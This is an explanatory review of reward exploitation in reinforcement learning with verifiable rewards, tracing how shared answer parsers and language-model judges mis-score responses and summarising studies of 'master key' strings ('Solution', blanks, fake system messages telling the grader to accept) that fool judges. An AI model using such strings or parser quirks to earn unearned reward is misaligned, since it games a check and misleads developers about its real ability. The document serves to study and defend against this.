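# Shared answer parsers and language-model judges as common points of reward exploitation

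## How one grader comes to score many tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, receives a number for it (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. For a language model, an attempt is a written response. A training run produces far too many responses for people to mark, so software called the grader marks them. The grader may be a few dozen lines of ordinary code or a second language model. The model being trained is called the policy.

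When a grader accepts some kind of wrong response, training reinforces that kind of response along with the right ones, and reward can rise without a matching rise in correctness. Researchers mostly call this reward hacking. A more literal name is reward exploitation, because the policy gains reward by triggering errors in the grader. The risk is larger when one grader scores thousands of tasks, because if it accepts a wrong response on one task, it may well accept similar responses on the others.

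Much of the work on this problem concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tülu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. Until then, the usual practice was to train a reward model on human preferences and use it to score each response. Tülu 3 replaced the reward model with a verification function, which takes the prompt and the response and returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. Training maximises the expected value of that function, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. The fixed reward in Tülu 3 was 10; later work often uses 1. A task is called "verifiable" if it has an answer to check against, even if the check is unreliable.

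### Following a response through an answer parser

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a word problem as an illustration. Ali had 21 dollars, and Leila gave him half of her 100 dollars. How much does Ali have now? The reference answer is 71. Suppose a policy writes some working and ends with the line "Answer: 21 + 50 = 71 dollars".

An answer parser is rule-based code that extracts the final answer from such a response, normalises it and compares it with the reference. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* is a short, real example. It keeps only the last 300 characters of the response, finds the last place in them where the word "Answer" is followed by a colon, and extracts the rest of that line, here "21 + 50 = 71 dollars".

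The code then normalises the answer. It drops everything before the last equals sign, deletes the spaces, and deletes any expression on a fixed list. The list contains "dollars", "hours" and "degrees", but also "meals", "sue" and "childrentickets", which suggests that somebody built it up case by case from particular datasets. Further rules tidy up LaTeX, the typesetting notation in which models write mathematics. This reduces the example to "71". The code normalises the reference in the same way and compares the two strings character by character. They match, so the reward is 1.

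Small formatting changes can reduce the reward for a correct answer to 0. If the last line is "Ali has 71 dollars", the search for "Answer:" finds nothing and the reward is 0. If it is "Answer: 71.", normalising doesn't remove the full stop, so "71." doesn't match "71" and the reward is again 0. Deleting units can also make the code accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "3 hours" and the response is "3 minutes", the code reduces both to "3" and accepts the response.

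Other parsers do more than compare strings. Math-Verify, described in Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), converts the extracted text into a symbolic expression and compares it mathematically with the reference answer, so 1/3 matches 0.333333. It can also compare matrices. The checker that the Qwen team wrote for its mathematical models also interprets LaTeX. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared these two with the simpler string-matching checker in verl, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, and found that such parsers rejected 14% of correct responses on average.

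### The same response through a judge

A judge is a language model that receives a prompt asking whether a response is correct. Zhao and colleagues write it as a function:

J(question, reference, response) → YES or NO

A YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO becomes 0. For the word problem, the judge receives the text about Ali and Leila, the reference answer 71 and the policy's response, and it should output YES. It should also output YES for "Ali has 71 dollars" and for "71." with the full stop. Judges are used because they can interpret answers written in forms that nobody anticipated.

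There is often some parsing around the judge as well. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for this purpose called General-Verifier. It receives the question, the reference and a short answer that other code has extracted from the response, then writes some reasoning and a verdict of true or false. If the extraction fails, the policy gets a reward of −0.5. The training code also has to turn the judge's prose into a number. In the example judge that Ding gives verl users in *Reward Loop*, the code tries to read the last paragraph of the judge's reply as a whole number and assigns 0 if that fails.

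Judges' prompts vary widely in what they include. Huang and colleagues gave their off-the-shelf judges only the reference and the extracted answer. They left out the question to keep the judge from overthinking the comparison, but included it for judges specially trained in verification. Ding's example prompt contains the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has separate prompts for training judges with a reference, judges without one, and judges that compare two responses.

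A judge with a reference answer has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which a small model can often do for problems it could never solve. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the solution is right, so a policy that becomes more capable than its judge may produce errors the judge cannot catch. Judges without references are still useful because many tasks have no answer key. Zhao and colleagues found that even judges with the correct answer in their prompt would accept certain contentless strings, which the researchers call master keys.

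Some pipelines combine the two types of grader. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (October 2026), a benchmark, first tries a symbolic comparison. If that fails or is inconclusive, it passes the response to a judge, together with the reference answer and a worked solution. The benchmark is used only for evaluation, but Huang and colleagues used the same order to compute training rewards. A combined grader accepts any answer that either part accepts, so it recovers correct answers that the parser rejected but also accepts any wrong answers that the judge accepts.

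### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses rejected. Ma and colleagues give the example of a physics question about the work done in pushing a box, where the reference answer was "4.9 J" and the policy answered "4.9 N·m". A newton-metre of work is a joule, so the answer was right, but the rule-based parser rejected it. Papers often report recall instead of the FNR, which is one minus recall.

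A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. For example, Zhao and colleagues show a judge accepting the single word "Solution" as a response to the question about Ali and Leila. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that a grader accepts.

False negatives withhold reward from good work and teach the policy to write answers in the form the parser recognises. If a policy learns to write "J" instead of "N·m", its reward rises but its physics doesn't improve. The answers were correct all along, and nobody would call this change cheating. False positives reward work that is wrong or absent, which makes reward exploitation possible. A grader can produce very few of them on ordinary responses and still be exploitable with one unusual string.

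### Why developers reuse graders

Hardly anyone can write a careful grader for every task in a large training set. Huang and colleagues point out that a comprehensive set of equivalence rules takes a long time to write and needs expertise in the subject, and that even careful rules miss edge cases. Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other fields, and used a single judge to score them all.

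Running costs also encourage developers to share one grader across tasks. Huang and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts at each training step and sampled eight responses to each, so they had 8,192 responses to grade before each policy update. One of their runs lasted 700 steps, or about 5.7 million responses. Ma and colleagues considered using a leading commercial model as the judge but decided it was too expensive at this scale. Instead, they used that model's verdicts to train General-Verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. A developer who has paid for one small, fast judge has a strong reason to use it for many tasks.

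One grader can also come to score many tasks because it is a library's default. In verl's source code, the basic reward manager scores every response with a function named default_compute_score unless the user supplies another. According to verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, the library comes with graders for two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The GSM8K grader expects the final answer after four hash marks. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, so a policy can earn a little reward without solving anything. Users may replace these graders with any function, and the library does not check whether the replacement makes sense. The documentation's own example returns the length of the response divided by 100.

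Developers also copy graders from one library to another. NVIDIA adapted the parser traced above from verl, and the file's header also carries copyright lines for EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Oumi derived its GSM8K grader from verl's. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a simplified version of the Qwen team's checker. Huang and colleagues trace that checker back to a framework for evaluating models, and another group later adopted it for training. A benchmark runs a parser on a finished model, which can't adapt to the parser's quirks, whereas a policy in training adapts to them at every step. A flaw that evaluators could tolerate for years may therefore become a problem once the same file computes rewards, and copying may carry it into libraries whose users have never heard of the original.

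*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses the same graders to compute training rewards and to score its evaluations. One judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers YES or NO, covers five datasets, including trivia questions, graduate-level science and medical examinations. Math-Verify covers three more. The project also had two judges from other model families re-score part of the output to rule out systematic errors from relying on a single judge. This was a sensible check on the evaluation, but it came after training and did not change the rewards.

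The number of tasks that share a grader varies. Of the 29,946 prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture, 7,473 come from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, so two extraction routines cover exactly half. The other half are instructions with a checkable constraint, and each type of constraint has its own function. *ReSyn* (2026) goes further and gives each training question its own verifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends verifiable rewards from mathematics and code to instruction following and general chat. As the range of tasks widens, writing rules for each one becomes harder, which makes a general-purpose judge more attractive.

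### What one wrong reward does to the policy

How much a single grading error matters depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes. Many of the experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the grader scores all of them. Each response then receives an advantage:

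A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the response's own reward. The same advantage applies to every token (each word or piece of a word) in the response. Training makes the tokens of a response with a positive advantage more likely and those of a response with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far one update can go.

Suppose a group has eight responses, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If the grader accepts one response and rejects seven, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The accepted response's normalized reward is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the grader accepts six, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.463, and each accepted response's normalized reward is about 0.54.

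| Accepted responses out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

(These figures divide by seven when computing the variance. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes GRPO with division by the full group size, which turns 2.47 into 2.65 and 0.54 into 0.58. The ratio between them stays the same.)

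If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) set out to reduce. A false positive gets the largest advantage when the policy cannot solve the problem at all. Suppose seven attempts at such a problem are honest failures and the eighth is only the word "Solution", which the judge accepts. A correct judge would have rejected all eight and left the policy unchanged. The error instead gives the empty response an advantage of 2.47 and the seven honest attempts negative advantages. On an easy question, where the judge also accepts five correct responses, the same error yields an advantage of 0.54.

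False negatives have the mirror image of this effect. A correct answer in an unusual format, alone among seven accepted responses, gets −2.47.

Whether an error comes from the grader or from the data makes a large difference across a whole run, though not within one group, because the formula applies to each group separately. Suppose the answer key for the question about Ali has a typo and reads 17. The policy may eventually learn to answer 17, but this affects only one prompt in the mixture, and the habit is useless on the next question, where 17 almost certainly won't match the key. Now suppose the key is correct but the judge accepts "Solution". That response has no connection with Ali or with arithmetic, and it can earn reward on any question where the judge makes the same mistake. The updates from all those questions add up because they raise the probability of the same few tokens.

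Many flaws fall between these cases. The parser that confuses 3 hours with 3 minutes has this flaw on every task it scores, but the policy can gain reward from it only when the reference answer includes a unit and the policy gets that unit wrong. A flaw can affect at most the tasks that share the grader, and how many it affects depends on the tasks and the policy.

Whether a policy exploits a grader's flaw also depends on chance at the start, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy has actually written. If a judge accepts certain strange strings but the policy never produces them, the rewards are the same as those from a judge without the flaw. Early exploitation depends on the policy's exposure to the flaw, which is how often it writes the pattern multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. The existence of a bug in a shared grader is therefore not enough to predict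 which flaws a policy will find, or how far an exploit will spread beyond the tasks where it first earned reward.

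## Static tests of answer parsers

A static test measures an answer parser's errors without training a model. Researchers collect responses from existing models, label each one right or wrong with a more trusted check, run the parser on the same responses, and count the disagreements. In most disagreements, the parser rejects a correct answer.

### How extraction and comparison go wrong

A parser must find the answer before it can check it, so developers often instruct the policy to put the answer inside \boxed{}, the LaTeX command for drawing a frame around text. A long response may contain several boxes. The checker used in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the last one, which usually works because conclusions come after working. But if a question has two solutions and the model boxes them separately,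 the checker extracts only one and rejects a correct response. Accepting a match in any box would fix this but create a worse problem. On a question whose answer is a single digit, a policy could box all ten digits and receive the reward every time.

Some responses have no box or other marker. The code can reject them, including correct ones such as "Ali has 71 dollars", or it can fall back on a guess, such as the first number in the text. In a response to the question about Ali, that number is likely to be the 21 or the 100 copied from the question, so the fallback would reject correct solutions. If the reference answer to another question equals a number in that question, the fallback might accept almost any response. A response can also contradict itself, with "the answer is 71" in the middle and "the answer is 17" at the end. If the parser extracts only one of these statements, the verdict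 depends on which one.

Once the parser has an answer, it has to compare it with the reference. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the reference answer to a probability question is 448/15625. The model set up the right formula and boxed 0.028672, which is exactly equal to the reference. An exact-match rule returns 0 because the LaTeX fraction and the decimal are different strings. Math-Verify, which compares values, accepted the answer, while the language-model judge in the same test rejected it. Cai and colleagues elsewhere describe their own checker as testing numerical equivalence, which should have accepted 0.028672, so the code behind this example was evidently stricter than the description.

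Fractions whose decimals never end are harder to grade. For example, 600/7 is 85.714..., so a model that answers 85.71 has rounded. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) counts that answer as correct, along with 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%. To accept 1.3%, a parser needs a relative tolerance of about 2.4%. On a question whose answer is 100, the same tolerance would also accept the wrong answers 98, 99, 101 and 102.

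Units cause errors because many parsers compare two expressions without using the question. Huang and colleagues show a trigonometry problem with the reference π/4 and the answer 45°. These are the same angle, but a parser that deletes the degree sign compares 45 with roughly 0.785. In another of their examples, the problem is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference is C_n^4, which denotes the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the parser rejected the model's equivalent answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

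### How often parsers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question, for a total of 8,000 examples. The responses came from four open models, two that write short solutions and two that reason at length. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked the labels by marking 1,000 examples by hand, and their marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

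The team then compared three parsers on the responses from one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the comparison on the general-science questions that Ma and colleagues collected. The table gives each parser's recall.

| Questions | verl's parser | Qwen team's checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
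| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| General science | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The paper's average rejection rate of 14% matches only the verl parser, whose recall averages 86%. The other two parsers average about 92% and 93% recall over the four mathematical sets, so interpreting LaTeX roughly halves the rejections, at least in mathematics. On general science, recall falls below 60% for all three, and Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. Answers in physics or finance include units, words and conventions that the parsers have no rules for.

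Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was above 99% almost everywhere, except for Math-Verify's 98.8% on Skywork-OR1 and 98% on general science. High precision suggests few false positives, but the FPR also depends on the proportion of responses that are correct. For example, if 600 of 1,000 responses are correct, a parser with 88% recall and 98.8% precision accepts 528 correct responses and about six of the 400 wrong ones, so its FPR is about 1.6%. At the same precision and recall, the FPR would be lower on a set with more wrong responses and higher on one with fewer.

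Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two models that reason at length and was higher on the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hard questions, which only strong models solve and which tend to have answers that rules handle badly. If that is right, the drop isn't caused by how strong models write. Comparing recall across models on the same questions would test this explanation. Either way, a parser that looked adequate when training began may reject a growing share of correct answers as the policy improves. All four models are far behind the current frontier.

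Xu and colleagues measured how many of a parser's rejections were wrong. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 mathematical problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. They marked the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based parser that can recognise some equivalent LaTeX expressions, and kept those that contained a boxed answer but earned no reward. Two language models then re-marked these 226,000 responses, and the researchers counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. By this measure, 87,000 of the responses (38.5%) were false negatives. A hand check of 200 of these confirmed 199 as false negatives.

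The paper's abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of rejected responses. The FNR must be much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If the parser correctly accepted nearly all of the 774,000 responses outside the rejected set, it missed 87,000 correct responses out of about 861,000, an FNR of around 10%. The true figure would be higher if many responses had no box. This rough estimate is close to the rate Huang and colleagues measured on mathematics.

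To find out why the parser failed, Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The table shows one of their examples from each class.

| Class | Reference answer | Response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 6 1/64 | 6.015625 |
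| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

Differences in wording were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. A one-line change could fix the spacing in "2 x", but no short rule will establish that "odd" means the same as "any odd number of participants". A general rule that ignored surrounding words would also ignore a "not".

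A few of the examples are debatable, including the rounded answers. The taxonomy treats x with a superscript 2 as a harmless variant of x with a subscript 2, though in most contexts the superscript means x squared. In another example, the reference lists the integers 10 to 14 and −2 to 2, but the response omits 10, so it is wrong unless someone miscopied it. These cases barely affect a count of 87,000, but they show that whether a parser is too strict depends on how exact an answer the question requires.

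Xu and colleagues also re-marked responses from training runs in which Prime Verifier supplied the rewards. On average, about 20% of the responses at each step were false negatives. By the end of training, about half of the prompts had produced at least one false negative (46.7% for one policy, 50.5% for another). They suggest that the policy was exploring formats that the parser couldn't read. But the share of prompts is cumulative and can only rise, so its growth is weak evidence for that explanation.

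Cai and colleagues compared rules with a judge on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's answers to 500 MATH problems. The rules produced 52 false negatives and no false positives, while the judge produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The paper reports these as shares of all 500 items, such as 10.4% for the rules' false negatives and 33.6% for the judge's false positives. This understates the error rates, because false negatives can occur only among correct answers and false positives only among wrong ones. The judge accepted 168 wrong answers, so at most 332 were correct and the rules' false-negative rate was at least about 16%. The judge also rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 were wrong and its false-positive rate was at least 40%.

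The standard used to decide which answers were right is less clear. The logs list Math-Verify's verdict next to the other two, which suggests that it was the standard. If so, the count of false positives leaves out any wrong answer that both the rules and Math-Verify accept. Even so, a few such cases could not explain a gap of 168 to 0.

### Wrong answers that parsers accept

Ordinary responses reveal few false positives, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) searches for them with fuzzing, a method of testing software by generating many awkward inputs. Ray wrote checkers with deliberate bugs, paired each with a stricter version, and ran both on the same generated responses. A response that the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit. The checkers evaluate mathematical answers, software tool calls in JSON format, and small programs.

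| Task | Buggy checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accepts the first number anywhere | Extracts the marked final answer |
| Mathematics | Accepts an answer with no marker | Requires "Final answer:" or a box |
| Mathematics | Ignores contradictory final answers | Rejects them |
| Mathematics | Accepts a nearby wrong value | Uses a tight tolerance |
| Tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist | Checks the tool's name and the values |
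| Tool calls | Ignores unexpected fields | Rejects them |
| Tool calls | Keeps one of two duplicate fields | Detects duplicates |
| Tool calls | Extracts JSON from surrounding text | Requires the JSON alone |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | Runs hidden tests too |
| Code | Accepts printed text that looks right | Requires the correct return value |
| Code | Can hang on an endless loop | Stops the program after a time limit |

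The mathematical tasks were simple arithmetic. Each of ten runs used 200 responses, 120 wrong and 80 right, which the generator varied by adding contradictions, removing markers, shifting values slightly or rewriting numbers as fractions and percentages. The buggy checker's false positive rate averaged 0.832 on these tasks, and was 0.869 for tool calls and 0.557 for code. The strict checker's rate was 0 for all three. In a separate trial with 20 programs modelled on a standard coding benchmark, the buggy checker accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict checker accepted none of them.

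These rates don't estimate how often real parsers fail. Ray planted the bugs, chose inputs to trigger them and wrote the strict checkers to catch them, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. Adding the repairs one at a time gave a more useful result. A mathematical checker that took the first number accepted 100 of the 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marker for the final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictions removed none of these, though it might have caught many wrong responses if it had come before the marker requirement. A tight numerical tolerance then removed all 28. For tool calls, the largest single reduction came from checking the values of the arguments, which halved the FPR from 0.748 to 0.374. For code, ignoring printed output and adding hidden tests were enough.

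Ray also tested how quickly a search could find an exploit by drawing responses from a fixed pool of templates, with the checker's accept-or-reject reward as its only feedback. Against the buggy mathematical checker, the search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials and within four queries in all 100. Against the strict checker it found none. If each query was an independent draw, a 94% success rate within two queries implies that about three quarters of the draws were exploits, so the speed mostly reflects the makeup of the pool. A language model trained on worked solutions would write such responses far less often, so it would be less exposed to the same bug.

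Ray tested two simple optimisers and did not train a language model. One optimiser kept the highest-scoring templates and mutated them, and the other was a small reinforcement learner with one adjustable weight per template. Both ended with an average reward of about 0.97 from the buggy mathematical checker, but the strict checker accepted only about 15% to 17% of their responses.

A policy also could not easily learn these templates, because filling them in requires the correct answer. A mathematical checker compares some extracted number with the reference, even when it extracts the number badly. To exploit the first-number rule on the question about Ali, a response has to begin with 71 and then conclude something else. The generator can write such a response because it has the reference answer. A policy would have to work out 71 itself, and would then have little reason to conclude something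 else. The exceptions are bugs that reward responses written without knowing the answer, such as a wide tolerance, which rewards estimates, or a rule that accepts any matching number, which rewards lists of guesses.

Ray's test of existing software is closer to real training. It ran 100 of the mathematical responses, 60 wrong and 40 right, through Math-Verify. Math-Verify accepted all 40 right responses and the 10 wrong ones labelled "partial answer", in which the correct value appears in a sentence but isn't presented as a final answer in the required form. A stricter checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted all of the right responses and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

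Whether those ten acceptances are errors depends on the contract, meaning the form of answer that the task demands. Ray's contract requires an explicit final answer, so a correct value in running prose counts as wrong. Under a looser contract, rejecting that value would be a false negative. The previous section counted a similar response, "Ali has 71 dollars", as a correct answer that the parser failed to read, but Ray's strict checker would count it as a failure to answer. Ray acknowledges that the verdict depends on the contract and calls the result a mismatch between what Math-Verify accepts and what the stricter contract allows. That mismatch is a real risk for a developer who needs one committed answer and assumes that Math-Verify enforces it.

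A fuzzing score of zero can mislead too. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, a standard JSON validator, which accepted none because it failed to parse any of them. The test therefore didn't show whether jsonschema would catch a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

### What a policy can gain from a parser's errors

The errors these studies found most often would mainly change how a policy formats its answers, for example from 0.028672 to 448/15625. This is mostly harmless and can even help readers. But when the parser rejects every correct response to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem. Xu and colleagues found that recovering false negatives improved training, as discussed in the section after next. The same errors also distort evaluations, as the later re-scoring of a public leaderboard shows.

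None of the four studies reports a training run in which a policy learned a formatting trick, such as boxing several candidate answers, and earned credit for problems it hadn't solved. Such a run would be stronger evidence of exploitation. It could still have happened elsewhere, since none of the studies set out to survey training runs for it. The closest case is a response in Cai and colleagues' examples to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100. The model miscopied the question and then repeatedly wrote an empty box. The judge accepted this, while the rules and Math-Verify both rejected it. The response came from a base model before any of this training, so the repetition was not a learned trick.

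Huang and colleagues provide some direct evidence against exploitation in one setting. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on DeepScaleR questions with Math-Verify as the only grader. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions and compared the parser's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses. The two stayed close throughout. The policy could have learned to exploit this widely used parser but did not, though a larger policy, a longer run or a looser parser might have produced a different result.

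Static counts alone would not have been enough to predict this. Cai and colleagues tested their rules on at least 168 wrong answers, and the rules accepted none of them. Zero errors in 168 trials is still consistent with a true FPR of up to about 1.8% on similar answers (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In a run like those of Huang and colleagues, with 8,192 responses per step, an FPR of 1.8% would mean more than 70 false rewards per step if half of the responses were wrong. These rewards would be dangerous if they all went to one pattern that the policy could repeat on any question.

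A sample of ordinary responses may not include patterns that exploit the parser, such as boxing ten guesses, because models that have never trained against a parser have little reason to produce them. A parser that accepts any matching box could therefore pass the test with a perfect score. Developers can partly fill this gap by writing suspicious responses themselves, as Ray did, and including some that show no knowledge of the answer.

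## Static tests of language-model judges

Responses that test a judge for false positives are easy to write, because a response with no answer is wrong on every question. Researchers can count each one the judge accepts as a false positive without a trusted label. Several teams have tested judges this way, and most of the judges accepted at least some of these responses often. Some of these judges grade ordinary responses well.

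### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues tested ten master keys. Four are non-word symbols: a blank, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are reasoning openers, phrases that might begin a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The team submitted each key as the response to every question in five test sets. Three sets are mathematical (GSM8K, MATH and four decades of problems from AIME, an American school competition), and two cover many subjects. The five sets contain 18,252 questions, so each judge gave about 180,000 verdicts.

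The table gives each judge's average FPR across the keys and test sets, and its highest FPR for any one key on any one test set. General judges are ordinary chat models with a grading prompt, while specialised judges have had extra training in grading.

| Judge | Kind | Average FPR | Worst FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | General | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | General | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 66.8% | 90.9% |
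| GPT-4o | General | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Specialised | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Specialised | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | General | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Specialised | 1.1% | 11.5% |

(The team also trained a judge of its own, Master-RM, to resist master keys. It belongs with the tests of repairs.)

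All of these models are now old, so the results for GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 are weak evidence about the same companies' current products. But the leading models of mid-2025 had the weakness too. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on more than half of the GSM8K questions, and Claude 4 accepted a blank on more than half of the MATH questions.

General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems, although its average looks tolerable. On the same problems, it accepted "Solution" 0.1% of the time and never accepted a full stop. A developer who had tested only those last two strings would have concluded that the judge was safe. The acceptance rate for a single string also varies greatly between test sets.

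Zhao and colleagues write that openers usually fool judges more often than symbols do. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the symbols 18% to 49% of the time and the three English openers 77% to 91% of the time. But Llama-3-70B accepted the symbols slightly more often than the openers on the same problems, and Claude 4 accepted the blank most often. Translations of the openers and similar phrases also fool judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K questions.

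Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed these failures. Five of the researchers marked 500 real responses by hand, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with their majority verdicts almost as closely as GPT-4o did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90). Yet its average false positive rate on master keys was more than four times GPT-4o's. The real responses presumably included few empty ones.

### Letting the judge reason, and taking a vote

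The standard prompt in these tests allowed the judge to answer only YES or NO. Two natural remedies are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its comparison before giving a verdict, and taking the majority of several sampled verdicts. Zhao and colleagues tried both together on four judges, with five verdicts per response.

| Judge | Average FPR, immediate verdict | Average FPR, reasoning and majority of five |
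|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |

(The Llama figures in the last column are means of the rates on the five sets.)

The average rate fell for three of the judges, but not far enough to make any of them usable. It more than tripled for Qwen2.5-7B, which had started as the best of the four. That judge's rate rose most on GSM8K, from 12.8% to 87.6%, and hardly changed on AIME. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 82% to about 8% on AIME but barely improved on GSM8K. The effect depends on both the judge and the questions, so a developer can't assume that it will be favourable.

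The experiment tested the two remedies together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Voting may do harm because it makes the judge's more likely verdict on a response even more likely, which reduces occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more frequent. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular response with probability 0.3, the majority of five independent verdicts accepts it with probability 0.16. If the probability is 0.8, the majority accepts it with probability 0.94.

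Voting across different judges should help more if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an estimate that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

### Thirteen patterns on 471 problems

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of strings on a narrower set of questions. They took 471 problems from DeepScaleR and wrote 13 types of worthless answer. Some types have no meaningful content, such as a lone "{" or 1,000 random characters. Others state that the answer is correct, in a single word ("TRUE"), in another language, or in a sentence such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct." The rest imitate instructions or verdicts, such as a fake system message telling the grader to accept the answer. For each problem, the team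 randomly drew one string of each type, giving each judge 6,123 wrong answers to grade.

| Judge | Average FPR over 13 types | Highest FPR, and the type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9%, answer explanation |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% | 35.0%, adversarial prefix |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5%, answer explanation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8%, answer explanation |
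| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 28.5%, answer explanation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5%, HTML or Markdown |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0%, false system message |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1%, answer explanation |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4%, answer explanation |

An "answer explanation" is a statement that the answer is correct, with a vague reason, as in "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems". An "adversarial prefix" is the boast quoted above. Models with extra training in mathematics were especially likely to accept these strings. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

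The two xVerify models were trained to grade and to output only "Correct" or "Incorrect". Huang and colleagues call such judges "discriminative", as opposed to "generative" judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost nothing fooled the xVerify models, although the smaller one has only half a billion parameters.

The team built the judge R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of that model's own gradings, keeping those that agreed with GPT-4o. On the hard cases left over by Math-Verify, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it also raised the false-positive rate from 21.7% to 35% on adversarial prefixes and from 1.7% to 32.5% on false system messages. Of the 13 false-positive rates, all rose except those for gibberish and repeated phrases. The training examples were gradings of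 genuine attempts at problems, so they probably included little nonsense for the judge to learn to reject.

The team normally showed the question only to trained judges, and the paper gives no separate prompt for the 13 patterns. If the team did the same here, the change of prompt may account for some of the rise, so the figures wouldn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

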